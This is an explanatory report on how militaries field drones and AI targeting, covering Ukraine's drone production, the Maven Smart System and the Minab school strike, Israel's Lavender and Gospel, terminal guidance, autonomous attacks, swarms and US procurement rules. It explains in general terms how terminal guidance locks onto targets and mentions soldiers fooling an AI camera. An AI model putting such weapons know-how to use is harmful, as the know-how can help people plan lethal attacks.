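In Ukraine, volunteers had been adapting hobby drones since Russia's first attack in 2014. After the full invasion of February 2022, donors sent the army thousands of quadcopters, small camera drones with four rotors, many of them made by the Chinese company DJI. Soldiers used them to correct artillery fire and to drop grenades into trenches. First-person-view drones came next. These are small machines descended from racing drones, and the pilot steers by the view from the onboard camera, usually crashing the drone into the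 target with an explosive charge. Most cost under $1,000, while the Switchblade, an American loitering munition, costs about $100,000, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026).

Some senior Ukrainian officers resisted new kinds of drones even with the country's survival at stake. The analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, in an interview that the highest levels initially resisted first-person-view drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because both seemed low-tech. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable back to its pilot, so a jammer cannot cut the connection. Russia gained an early advantage while Ukraine's leaders hesitated. Units at the front kept demanding the drones, and the leaders gave way because the alternative was to lose more ground. In peacetime, such a mistake can last much longer. The US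 Army spent a decade trying unsuccessfully to use drones to assist its helicopter pilots.

Ukraine's output of first-person-view drones then rose, by official figures, from about 20,000 a month at the start of 2024 to about 200,000 a month a year later. Russia and Ukraine now each make millions of uncrewed systems a year.

The Ukrainian government helped by cutting the time it takes to approve a new drone for use by the armed forces from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Short trials are easier to justify for a drone than for a fighter jet, because a failure costs a few hundred dollars and there is no pilot on board to kill. They probably let more bad designs through, and the soldiers who receive those designs suffer for it. But a two-year trial would have been of little use in Ukraine, because the jamming a drone had to survive could change several times before the trial ended.

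Units and manufacturers also deal with each other directly. When Russian jammers start blocking a radio frequency, a drone unit can tell the manufacturer, often in a phone message, and the next batch may arrive with a different radio a few weeks later. Many units make smaller changes in their own workshops. The government has added a reward scheme in which units submit video of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment from an online catalogue. Manufacturers whose drones hit more often therefore sell more, without an official in Kyiv having to choose the best design. By comparison, the US Navy's aeronautics bureau, which was quick by the standards of the 1930s, took about four years to get a new dive-bomber from request to squadron.

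Most of the components came from China, whose factories already made motors, flight controllers, cameras and batteries in enormous numbers for hobbyists and film crews. A Ukrainian workshop could therefore assemble a weapon without the industrial base that Gilli and Gilli thought essential, because a civilian industry abroad had already done the difficult engineering. This leaves Ukraine dependent on the Chinese government, which is friendly to Russia and has tightened its controls on drone exports since 2023. Chinese companies also supply Russian factories. Some Ukrainian firms have learned to build drones without Chinese parts, but Steckler doubts that the United States could do so in bulk, since the alternatives it would need do not yet exist.

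Drones also need pilots, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025. That is about as many pilots as the US Navy had in 1945, after four years of wartime expansion. Training drone pilots is much easier, because learning to fly a small drone takes weeks rather than a year or more, but it was still a huge task for an army short of soldiers. Steckler notes that most first-person-view drones are only as effective as their pilots. This is one reason makers have started to add terminal guidance.

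Formal reorganisation came late. Ukraine created a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, two years after soldiers began flying donated quadcopters and well after ordinary brigades had set up their own drone teams.

America's long experience with Predator did little to prepare it for a war like Ukraine's. The reviewer in Studies in Intelligence agrees with Schneider and Macdonald that the American arsenal, with its large remotely piloted aircraft, is poorly suited to such a war. The Air Force had succeeded for two decades against insurgents who had no air defences, so it had little reason to buy drones that it expected to lose.

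### Price, supply, threat or organisation

The order of events was different in each case.

| Case | What changed first | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Threat: Egyptian and Syrian air defences | A new squadron, then Israeli-made drones | 13 years from first trials to the Bekaa Valley |
| Predator | Supply: GPS and satellite links made a usable drone possible | Rivalry between services, then war | 7 years from first flight to armed missions |
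| Armed-drone exports | Supply: China began to sell | Purchases by states that Washington had refused or that wanted status | 18 new owners in 9 years |
| Ukraine | Price: consumer electronics became cheap | Threat, then mass supply, then formal reorganisation | About 3 years from donated quadcopters to 200,000 drones a month |

Price mattered least for the large drones. Ehrhard considers the cheap drone a harmful myth, because each generation of enthusiasts promised savings and then lost support when the drones turned out to be expensive. In Ukraine, a low price was essential, because no country could afford to lose millions of $100,000 drones a year.

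Cheap drones had been on sale for years before 2022, and Islamic State had shown what they could do, but regular armies still did not buy them in large numbers. A serious threat was not enough either. In the 1970s the US Air Force was very worried about Soviet air defences and spent billions of dollars on drones, but it got nothing it could use in Europe. Drones seem to have spread quickly only when a government badly wanted them and could buy ones that already worked at a price it could afford.

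Organisation was the last thing to change both in Ukraine and among American drone pilots, but the delay was about two years in Ukraine and well over a decade in the US. Ukraine's army was fighting for survival, while the US Air Force could have lost every Predator without putting the country in danger. This difference in threat may explain only part of the gap, because the weapons were also very different. Armies at peace offer a better test of how much the threat matters, because since 2022 they have been able to buy the same cheap parts as Ukraine and watch the results on video without facing an invasion.

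## How far had autonomous targeting been fielded by the end of 2026?

By the end of 2026, militaries had gone much further in fielding some kinds of system than others. American and Israeli headquarters routinely used targeting software, and Ukraine and Russia were fitting terminal guidance to small drones. There was much less evidence of weapons that pick out vehicles or people by themselves. The table shows the furthest of the five milestones that each kind of system had reached. Company announcements, parades and trials do not count towards any milestone.

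| Kind of system | Furthest milestone | Main users | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive guns such as Phalanx | Spread to many states | More than twenty states | Strong |
| Loitering munitions that search for radars | Official entry into service | Israel and several buyers | Strong |
| Targeting software | Routine use in wartime headquarters | United States, Israel | Strong on use, weak on how carefully people check the results |
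| Terminal guidance on small drones | Purchase in quantity, with routine use in some units | Ukraine, Russia | Good, but without a reliable count |
| Weapons that search for vehicles or people | First combat use, probably | Ukraine, Russia | Weak, mostly from makers and enemies |
| Drone swarms | First combat use | Israel, a few Ukrainian units | A handful of press reports |
| Chinese swarms and drone motherships | None confirmed | China | Tests, parades and state media |

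### How Maven processes a target

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir now builds. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to search drone video. The fullest public account of how it works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst checks the label. If she wants to attack, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons nearby and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. She chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and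 watches the result there.

Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimates that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Much of Maven's gain in speed therefore comes from removing clerical work rather than from letting a machine make decisions.

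In late 2024 Maven also gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officers can use it to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

### Five thousand targets a day, and 340 strikes

The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced computer-vision models for Maven. The official gave them to the journalist Katrina Manson for her book on the project. Steckler reports that, by the official's figures, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once they also had Claude.

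These figures describe how many targets the staff can process, but the number of strikes has been much lower. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, or 7 per cent of what the official said Maven could handle. Something other than Maven's capacity must have limited the strikes, probably the supply of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) recounts that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Manson warned in an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the thousand strikes of the first day may not have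 been due to AI.

There is better evidence that Maven saves labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who ran urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, but the difference in staff was about a hundredfold, so the saving could be much smaller in war and still be large.

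Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The models have probably improved since then. A tool with that accuracy can still be very useful for suggesting where an analyst should look, but it is poorly suited to attacking what it finds.

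The highest speed figure is also for an arrangement that the Pentagon has ordered its suppliers to end. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their work for the military. Anthropic has challenged the decision in court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but there is no public information on whether any of these models works as well inside Maven.

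### From pilot project to standard equipment

In February 2024, seven years after the project began, Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 it had over 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, an approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands the following month (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

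The number of users overstates how many people pick targets, since Maven also handles planning and other headquarters work. A better sign of routine use is that Maven has replaced older systems, which headquarters can't easily go back to. The Pentagon's AI chief puts the number replaced at "six, eight, ten," according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

Maven's spread so far fits Horowitz's 2018 prediction that the armed services would absorb it fairly easily. It spread through existing headquarters, and no high-status job disappeared. Even this easy case took about nine years from the project's start to wide use, and the war with Iran accounted for much of the growth in the final year.

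### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead.

The site had once been part of a military base. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), summarised American press reports of the Pentagon investigators' findings. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

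In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on a misidentified group of civilians in 2021. The September reports were more critical of the software, or at least of how people used it. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. The Pentagon's investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

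Both accounts can be true. Bad data also led an American bomber to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, long before software like Maven existed. In Minab, though, some of the staff seem to have relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform, and no person did the check instead. If that is right, it is further evidence that Maven had become routine, because people tend to question a new tool more than a familiar one. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions had caused many past mistakes, and that AI which copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster.

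On 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US Congress that an "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The person who presses it often lacks the time, information or means to challenge a recommendation.

If 20 people each worked a 12-hour day and reviewed every target individually, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time at 1,000 targets a day, and less than three at 5,000. The actual number of reviewers in the Iran war is not public, and staff had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long in advance. But a person can keep formally approving every strike while doing less and less of the thinking. Under the Pentagon's definitions, Maven is not an autonomous weapon whether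 the reviewer takes an hour or ten seconds, so those definitions do not capture this change.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel reached routine use earlier. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender as tools for precise targeting that process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. In 2023 and 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers that gave a fuller and much less flattering account.

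By that account, Gospel recommends buildings to attack and Lavender recommends people. Lavender scores Gaza residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army's own checks had found Lavender was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants. It calls Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently.

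Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the magazine relied on six anonymous officers for its report on Lavender and the army has an interest in denying what they said. It matters less for working out when the software was fielded, since both sides agree that staff used it during the war. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, has also said publicly that a target-generating system produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where analysts had once produced about 50 a year.

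Other states can buy such software. NATO's military headquarters bought a version of Maven in 2025, and Ukraine used another Palantir product in 2022 to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence before it retook the city of Kherson. But an ally with few drones or satellites of its own will get much less out of the software.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine and Russia

The pilot of a first-person-view drone often loses the video feed just before impact. Russian and Ukrainian troops put jammers near what they want to protect, so interference gets worse as the drone approaches. The drone also has to fly low at the end, where hills and buildings can block its radio signal.

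Terminal guidance covers these last few hundred metres. The pilot flies to the area, finds a vehicle on the screen and locks a marker onto it. A small processor on the drone stores what the target looks like, finds it again in each new camera frame, and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. If the link fails, the drone keeps steering toward the target. It can still miss if smoke hides the target, the vehicle drives under trees, or the software starts following a similar shape nearby.

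Ukrainian units have reportedly bought modules of this kind for about $300. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who studied Ukraine's use of AI, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If those figures are right, the module more than pays for itself and also saves pilots' time. Without it, an average of five to ten $1,000 drones are needed for one to reach its target, at a total cost of $5,000 to $10,000. With it, each drone costs $1,300, and the average cost per drone that reaches its target falls to between $1,600 and $1,900.

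However, these figures do not come from a controlled trial, and the gain is probably smaller on an average day. Ukrainian units have increasingly turned to fibre-optic drones, which solve the same problem with a cable, and that would be hard to explain if a cheap module worked this well everywhere. A drone that reaches its target also does not always destroy it.

The most famous use of terminal guidance was on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked airbases deep inside Russia with 117 drones that it had smuggled close to them. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, people chose the targets, and the drones could finish the attack even if they lost contact. This was an elite operation that had taken a long time to prepare, so it is little evidence of what ordinary brigades had fielded.

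The best recent evidence on first-person-view drones is from the summer and autumn of 2026. Steckler writes that many now include some AI, but that its abilities remain limited. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said in September that "some" of them continue towards their targets by computer vision after losing GPS or their link, as Harper reports in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (2026). Neither Steckler nor Caine says what share of drones can do this. Terminal guidance has clearly been used in combat and bought in quantity, but it is hard to say whether an average Ukrainian battalion can count on having it.

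Russia has followed a similar path. Videos of its Lancet loitering munition show what looks like an automatic lock on the target, and Ukrainian specialists have found Nvidia processors in several newer Russian drones. Wreckage is good evidence that a drone could run such software, but it doesn't show what the software was doing when the drone attacked.

### Attacks in which nobody chose the target

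In March 2020, forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons had "hunted down" their convoys. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon system and said that such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

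The panel's report did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or attacked in autonomous mode, though many newspapers took it as describing the first time a machine had killed people autonomously. Nor did it explain how the panel knew which settings the drone's users had chosen. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone could navigate by itself but that an operator had to choose the target. STM had also advertised the drone's machine-learning abilities, so its denial is not decisive either. The Libyan case is best treated as a possible first use, too uncertain to serve as a starting date in a forecast.

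Later claims are more specific. In October 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, and that Ukrainian forces had used it on a small scale to find and attack targets without human control. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia was using a drone called the V2U near the city of Sumy, and that the drone searched for and selected its own targets. Both sources had reason to exaggerate, since Saker was selling its drone and Ukraine was describing an enemy's weapon, but it would be surprising if all these reports were false. Both armies need drones that work under jamming, and a drone that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it needs little further development to search for one.

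Drones that reliably find targets on their own may be further off. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. An army with plenty of pilots therefore loses more than it gains by taking them out of the search, except where jamming is so heavy that piloted drones can't attack at all. This probably explains why reports of autonomous attacks describe small numbers, while drones with terminal guidance are common.

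Video of a strike looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target. Only the unit and perhaps the manufacturer have records that would show the difference. Project Ploughshares writes that loitering munitions "capable of identifying and striking targets autonomously" have already appeared in battle. That claim about capability is fairly safe, but how often anyone has used the weapons that way remains unknown. An army might reach routine autonomous use some time before outsiders can prove it.

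### Swarms, and what is known about China

A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that share information and divide up the work without a pilot for each one, though journalists often use the word for any large number of drones. The 117 drones that attacked the Russian airbases each had their own operator, so they were not a swarm in the strict sense.

Israel's army reportedly used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 to find and attack militants. The best account of more regular use is a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025 about software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. One Ukrainian unit had used it in combat more than a hundred times, usually with one scout drone and two carrying small bombs. People set the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes with one another. The largest group the unit had used in combat was eight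 drones, far fewer than the hundreds that planners talk about.

The United States has had trouble even buying enough suitable drones. Its Replicator programme had reportedly delivered hundreds of the planned thousands by August 2025. The best recent American success with autonomy at sea was a rescue that involved no targeting. In June 2026 an autonomous boat, the Corsair, found and picked up two army helicopter pilots who had crashed near Oman.

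China has given more impressive demonstrations. In 2017 a state-owned electronics company flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together. Project Ploughshares describes later tests of several swarm systems and an urban warfare exercise in which soldiers worked with drone swarms and "robot wolves" (armed four-legged robots). It also describes the Jiu Tian, a very large drone designed to carry up to 100 smaller ones over a range of 6,400 kilometres. Chinese state media reported that the Jiu Tian first flew in December 2025. Carrying 100 drones is mostly a problem of aircraft design and doesn't show that they can coordinate an attack once released.

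China's official policy is clearer than what equipment it has fielded. According to the Belfer Center, China affirmed in 2020 that adopting AI and other advanced technology, which it calls "intelligentization", was part of its plan to modernise its armed forces by 2035. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, but this isn't evidence of what equipment Chinese brigades have.

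China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no captured drones to examine and no soldiers telling reporters what fails. Its army could have thousands of autonomous weapons in ordinary units, or only a few well-rehearsed display teams. Chinese factories already supply most of the parts for both sides' drones in Ukraine, and could certainly equip ordinary units on that scale. It is much harder to see from outside whether China's officers have trained with such weapons under heavy jamming and would trust them.

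## What slows fielding today, and which obstacles give way in war?

The United States has the world's largest military budget and several of the leading AI companies, but it has struggled to get even simple drones to ordinary units. Steckler's study, published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank in August 2026, gives the fullest account of why. He uses autonomous drones as his example because he considers them among the hardest kinds of military AI to field.

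### Eight obstacles

Steckler drew on his service as an Army aviation officer, published reports, and interviews with officials, soldiers, company staff and analysts. He sorted the obstacles he found into eight kinds, which he says often overlap.

| Obstacle | What it covers | Example | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Making autonomy work on a real drone | Object-recognition models small enough for a drone | About 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions |
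| Cultural | Resistance to change within the forces | Pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones | About a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Bureaucratic | Rules on what to buy and how | Replicator | Hundreds of drones in two years instead of thousands |
| Political | Congress, companies, campaigners and voters | Retiring the Global Hawk surveillance drone | More than a decade of failed attempts |
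| Industrial | Factories, workers and parts | Factory wages | $500 a month at one Ukrainian maker, over $5,000 in the US |
| Testing | Proving that a system works and is safe | Fire Scout | Six years from first flight to clearance |
| Integration | Getting units to train with a system and trust it | Training operators of the Army's larger drones | At least a year each |
| Oversight | Human approval of missions and strikes | Aircrews waiting for permission to fire | Five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s, up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

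The technical problems come partly from weight. A small drone can carry only a light computer and battery, so it has to run a cut-down version of the software. Enemies will also try to fool the software. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Data are also scarce. The driverless-car company Waymo has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars work, and the cars still need help from remote operators. No army has comparable data for a battlefield it has yet to fight on.

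Politics can keep money committed to old equipment. The Air Force wanted to retire the Global Hawk and spend the money on a drone better able to survive jamming, but congressional committees repeatedly blocked the retirement because they objected, perhaps rightly, to the Air Force's plans for a replacement.

American drones are more expensive to build because the United States limits the use of Chinese parts in its weapons. One manufacturer told CNN that the limits made drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build there. The manufacturer may be exaggerating, but the Pentagon's competition for cheap drones, with over $1 billion in contracts at stake, suggests that American firms are behind. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner won the first phase by more than ten points out of a hundred.

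Integration depends on people who have good reasons to be careful. During the US Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, one warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Removing oversight changes what the military has fielded, unlike removing the other obstacles. If commanders stop approving each strike, their targeting software becomes part of an autonomous weapon system.

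Steckler's interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but the interviews are too few to measure how many years each obstacle adds, and he doesn't try to. The delays also run at the same time, as they did for aircraft carriers, so halving testing time would save nothing if the factory were still waiting for motors.

### Replicator's promise of thousands

When the Pentagon launched Replicator in August 2023, it promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, all cheap enough to be expendable. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblade loitering munitions, which cost about $100,000 each.

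Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, wanted to move quickly without creating "new bureaucracy", so she gave the programme no budget line of its own. The money came from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, which insisted on using their existing contracts instead of faster ones. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and Steckler suspects that some of its officers lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. After the committee picked the Switchblade, one office managed the aircraft and another its warhead, although neither is useful without the other.

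Weak American manufacturing also limited the number of drones. Units received them without new doctrine on how to fight with them. Earlier testing had not prepared the Switchblade for heavy jamming, and it had performed poorly in Ukraine.

Officials gave a more favourable account. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?*, published in September 2025, reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, considered itself on track as of August to deliver the planned number. The Belfer researchers saw early promise in this but doubted whether the Pentagon could repeat the process. The programme's two years were supposed to end that August, so being on track did not mean it had delivered on time.

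Replicator was fast by the Pentagon's standards, as Steckler accepts. It got hundreds of weapons to units in two years, and the Pentagon often takes longer than that to define what it needs. However, the Switchblade already existed when Replicator began, so the programme mostly showed how quickly the Pentagon could buy a finished product. The low numbers also matter more for this kind of weapon than for most, because a few hundred would not last long in a war like Ukraine's, where the army uses about 9,000 drones a day.

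### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

In 2006 a US Army task force in Iraq paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. The aviation brigade's commander later said that missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked together. A commander's own estimate is weak evidence, but the idea was promising, and the task force kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned.

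The Army returned to the idea in 2014, mainly to replace the scout helicopters it was retiring. It chose the Shadow, a surveillance drone it already owned. An Apache pilot could take control of the Shadow from the cockpit, and the drone was supposed to find and mark targets while the helicopter stayed behind cover.

Pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones worked badly. An Apache could take off quickly and fly in wind and rain that kept the Shadow on the ground. The Apache's crew was already busy, and working with the drone meant looking away from the helicopter's own sensors to deal with technical faults. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the drone, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war.

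The Army still kept the programme going until 2025. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with the pairing. An Army journal was still publishing praise for the pairing in late 2024, months after the Army announced it would retire the Shadow. Officers who reported success won promotion, and junior leaders had few ways to report that the programme was failing.

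Some of this was a technical failure, since the Shadow couldn't fly in bad weather whatever the Army's attitude. Culture better explains why the Army chose an unsuitable drone and then took ten years to give up on it. Ehrhard found almost no evidence of pilots blocking drones to protect their jobs, and the Apache case is compatible with that, because the Army's pilots accepted drones as helpers for helicopters. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones, warning that they would start "taking away from manned platforms".

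Forecasters can't assume that units want a system in combat just because it has been officially fielded. By most official measures, the Army had fielded the Shadow with its Apache squadrons. The squadrons owned the drones, trained with them and reported good results, but some did not want them in combat.

### Fire Scout and the testing office

An urgent request from US commanders in 2011 led to the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter meant to fly from ships and watch for targets. The Navy signed a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew the next year. Development and trials took six more years, and the Pentagon cleared it for operations in 2019, eight years after the request. The Navy used it in small numbers, grounded it for months after accidents in 2020, and decided to retire it in 2024.

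Much of the testing time in those eight years was spent fixing the aircraft. It had accidents even after six years of trials, and they would probably have happened sooner if it had been cleared in 2015. Much of the testing time for the THAAD missile-defence system also went to fixing the weapon. Lockheed won the contract in 1992, failed test after test from 1995, and admitted to Congress that it had rushed development and neglected quality control. The Army did not field THAAD until 2008.

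Testing is still expensive. RAND attributes to it 21 per cent of development costs for aeroplanes and 15 per cent for guided weapons. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its central testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. Two former directors of testing warned that the forces could receive new weapons that fail when most needed.

Having fewer testers may not speed up fielding, because a new weapon still has to pass through the office that remains, and Steckler expects soldiers to avoid systems they don't trust. Other checks may be weak as well. Congressional auditors reported in October that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Some of the projects they examined were for recognising targets and seeing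 through camouflage.

### Twelve years for a major weapon

The Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The average has risen since the previous year, and GAO expects it to rise further because several programmes have postponed important steps without changing their delivery dates. At the current pace, a weapon the Pentagon starts developing in 2027 would reach its first units in about 2039.

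This average is for the most expensive programmes, such as warships and combat aircraft, so it would be a poor forecast for a quadcopter or a programme like Maven, but it is more relevant to large uncrewed ships and aircraft. The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has made faster buying a priority. In 2025 the Pentagon abolished its notoriously slow system for deciding what equipment the forces needed. It also replaced its many programme offices with executives who each control a group of weapons, which should prevent the kind of split that affected the Switchblade. Congress put parts of two reform bills into the annual defence law for 2026. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation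 of a single manager for uncrewed systems in July 2026. In November he issued another memo, meant to speed up the slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) notes that he soon had to reissue it.

Some of the changes could cause delays. The Pentagon lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025, including people who knew how to carry out purchases. The old requirements system was slow, but companies learned from it what the forces wanted. Putting one office in charge does not guarantee faster fielding. A single office has run the F-35 fighter for three services since 2001, and the programme has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

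The record of earlier reforms is also discouraging. An official Army history of attempts between 1960 and 2009 found that repeated studies made similar recommendations and produced only "minor improvements". Forecasters should probably expect modest gains from the current effort too, at least for large weapons, although it has stronger political support than most and the war in Ukraine has made the dangers of delay easier to see.

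### The review of autonomous weapons

The 2023 text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The weapon needs both approvals again if later changes to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings take it outside the original approval. That could be a serious burden for a weapon whose software changes every few weeks, depending on how officials interpret the rule.

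There is little public evidence that the review has delayed anything. In 2022, ten years after the directive first appeared, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The services may not have had a weapon that needed the review, or they may have avoided designs that would need it because they expected it to be slow or embarrassing. Officials repeatedly refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

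The directive also allows exemptions and waivers. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version exempts some supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, if they fire only at equipment. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when a military need is urgent. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

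On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI quickly. The memorandum also asks for rigorous testing and for systems that people can control, so it does not settle whether the new directive should be looser.

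The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not seem to have published an update. Until it does, the 2023 rules remain the best guide to the requirements a new weapon has to meet.

Other rules are changing in different directions. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger part in choosing targets, according to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

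### Anthropic and the limits a supplier can set

The companies that make the software can also set rules about its use, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over Claude. The June memorandum, which applies to every supplier, orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that the forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

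The government worries that a supplier could withdraw a tool in the middle of a war, or overrule a decision that belongs to elected leaders and their commanders. But Steckler notes that AI companies themselves doubt whether their models are reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. Those doubts give the companies some reason to say what their models should not be used for.

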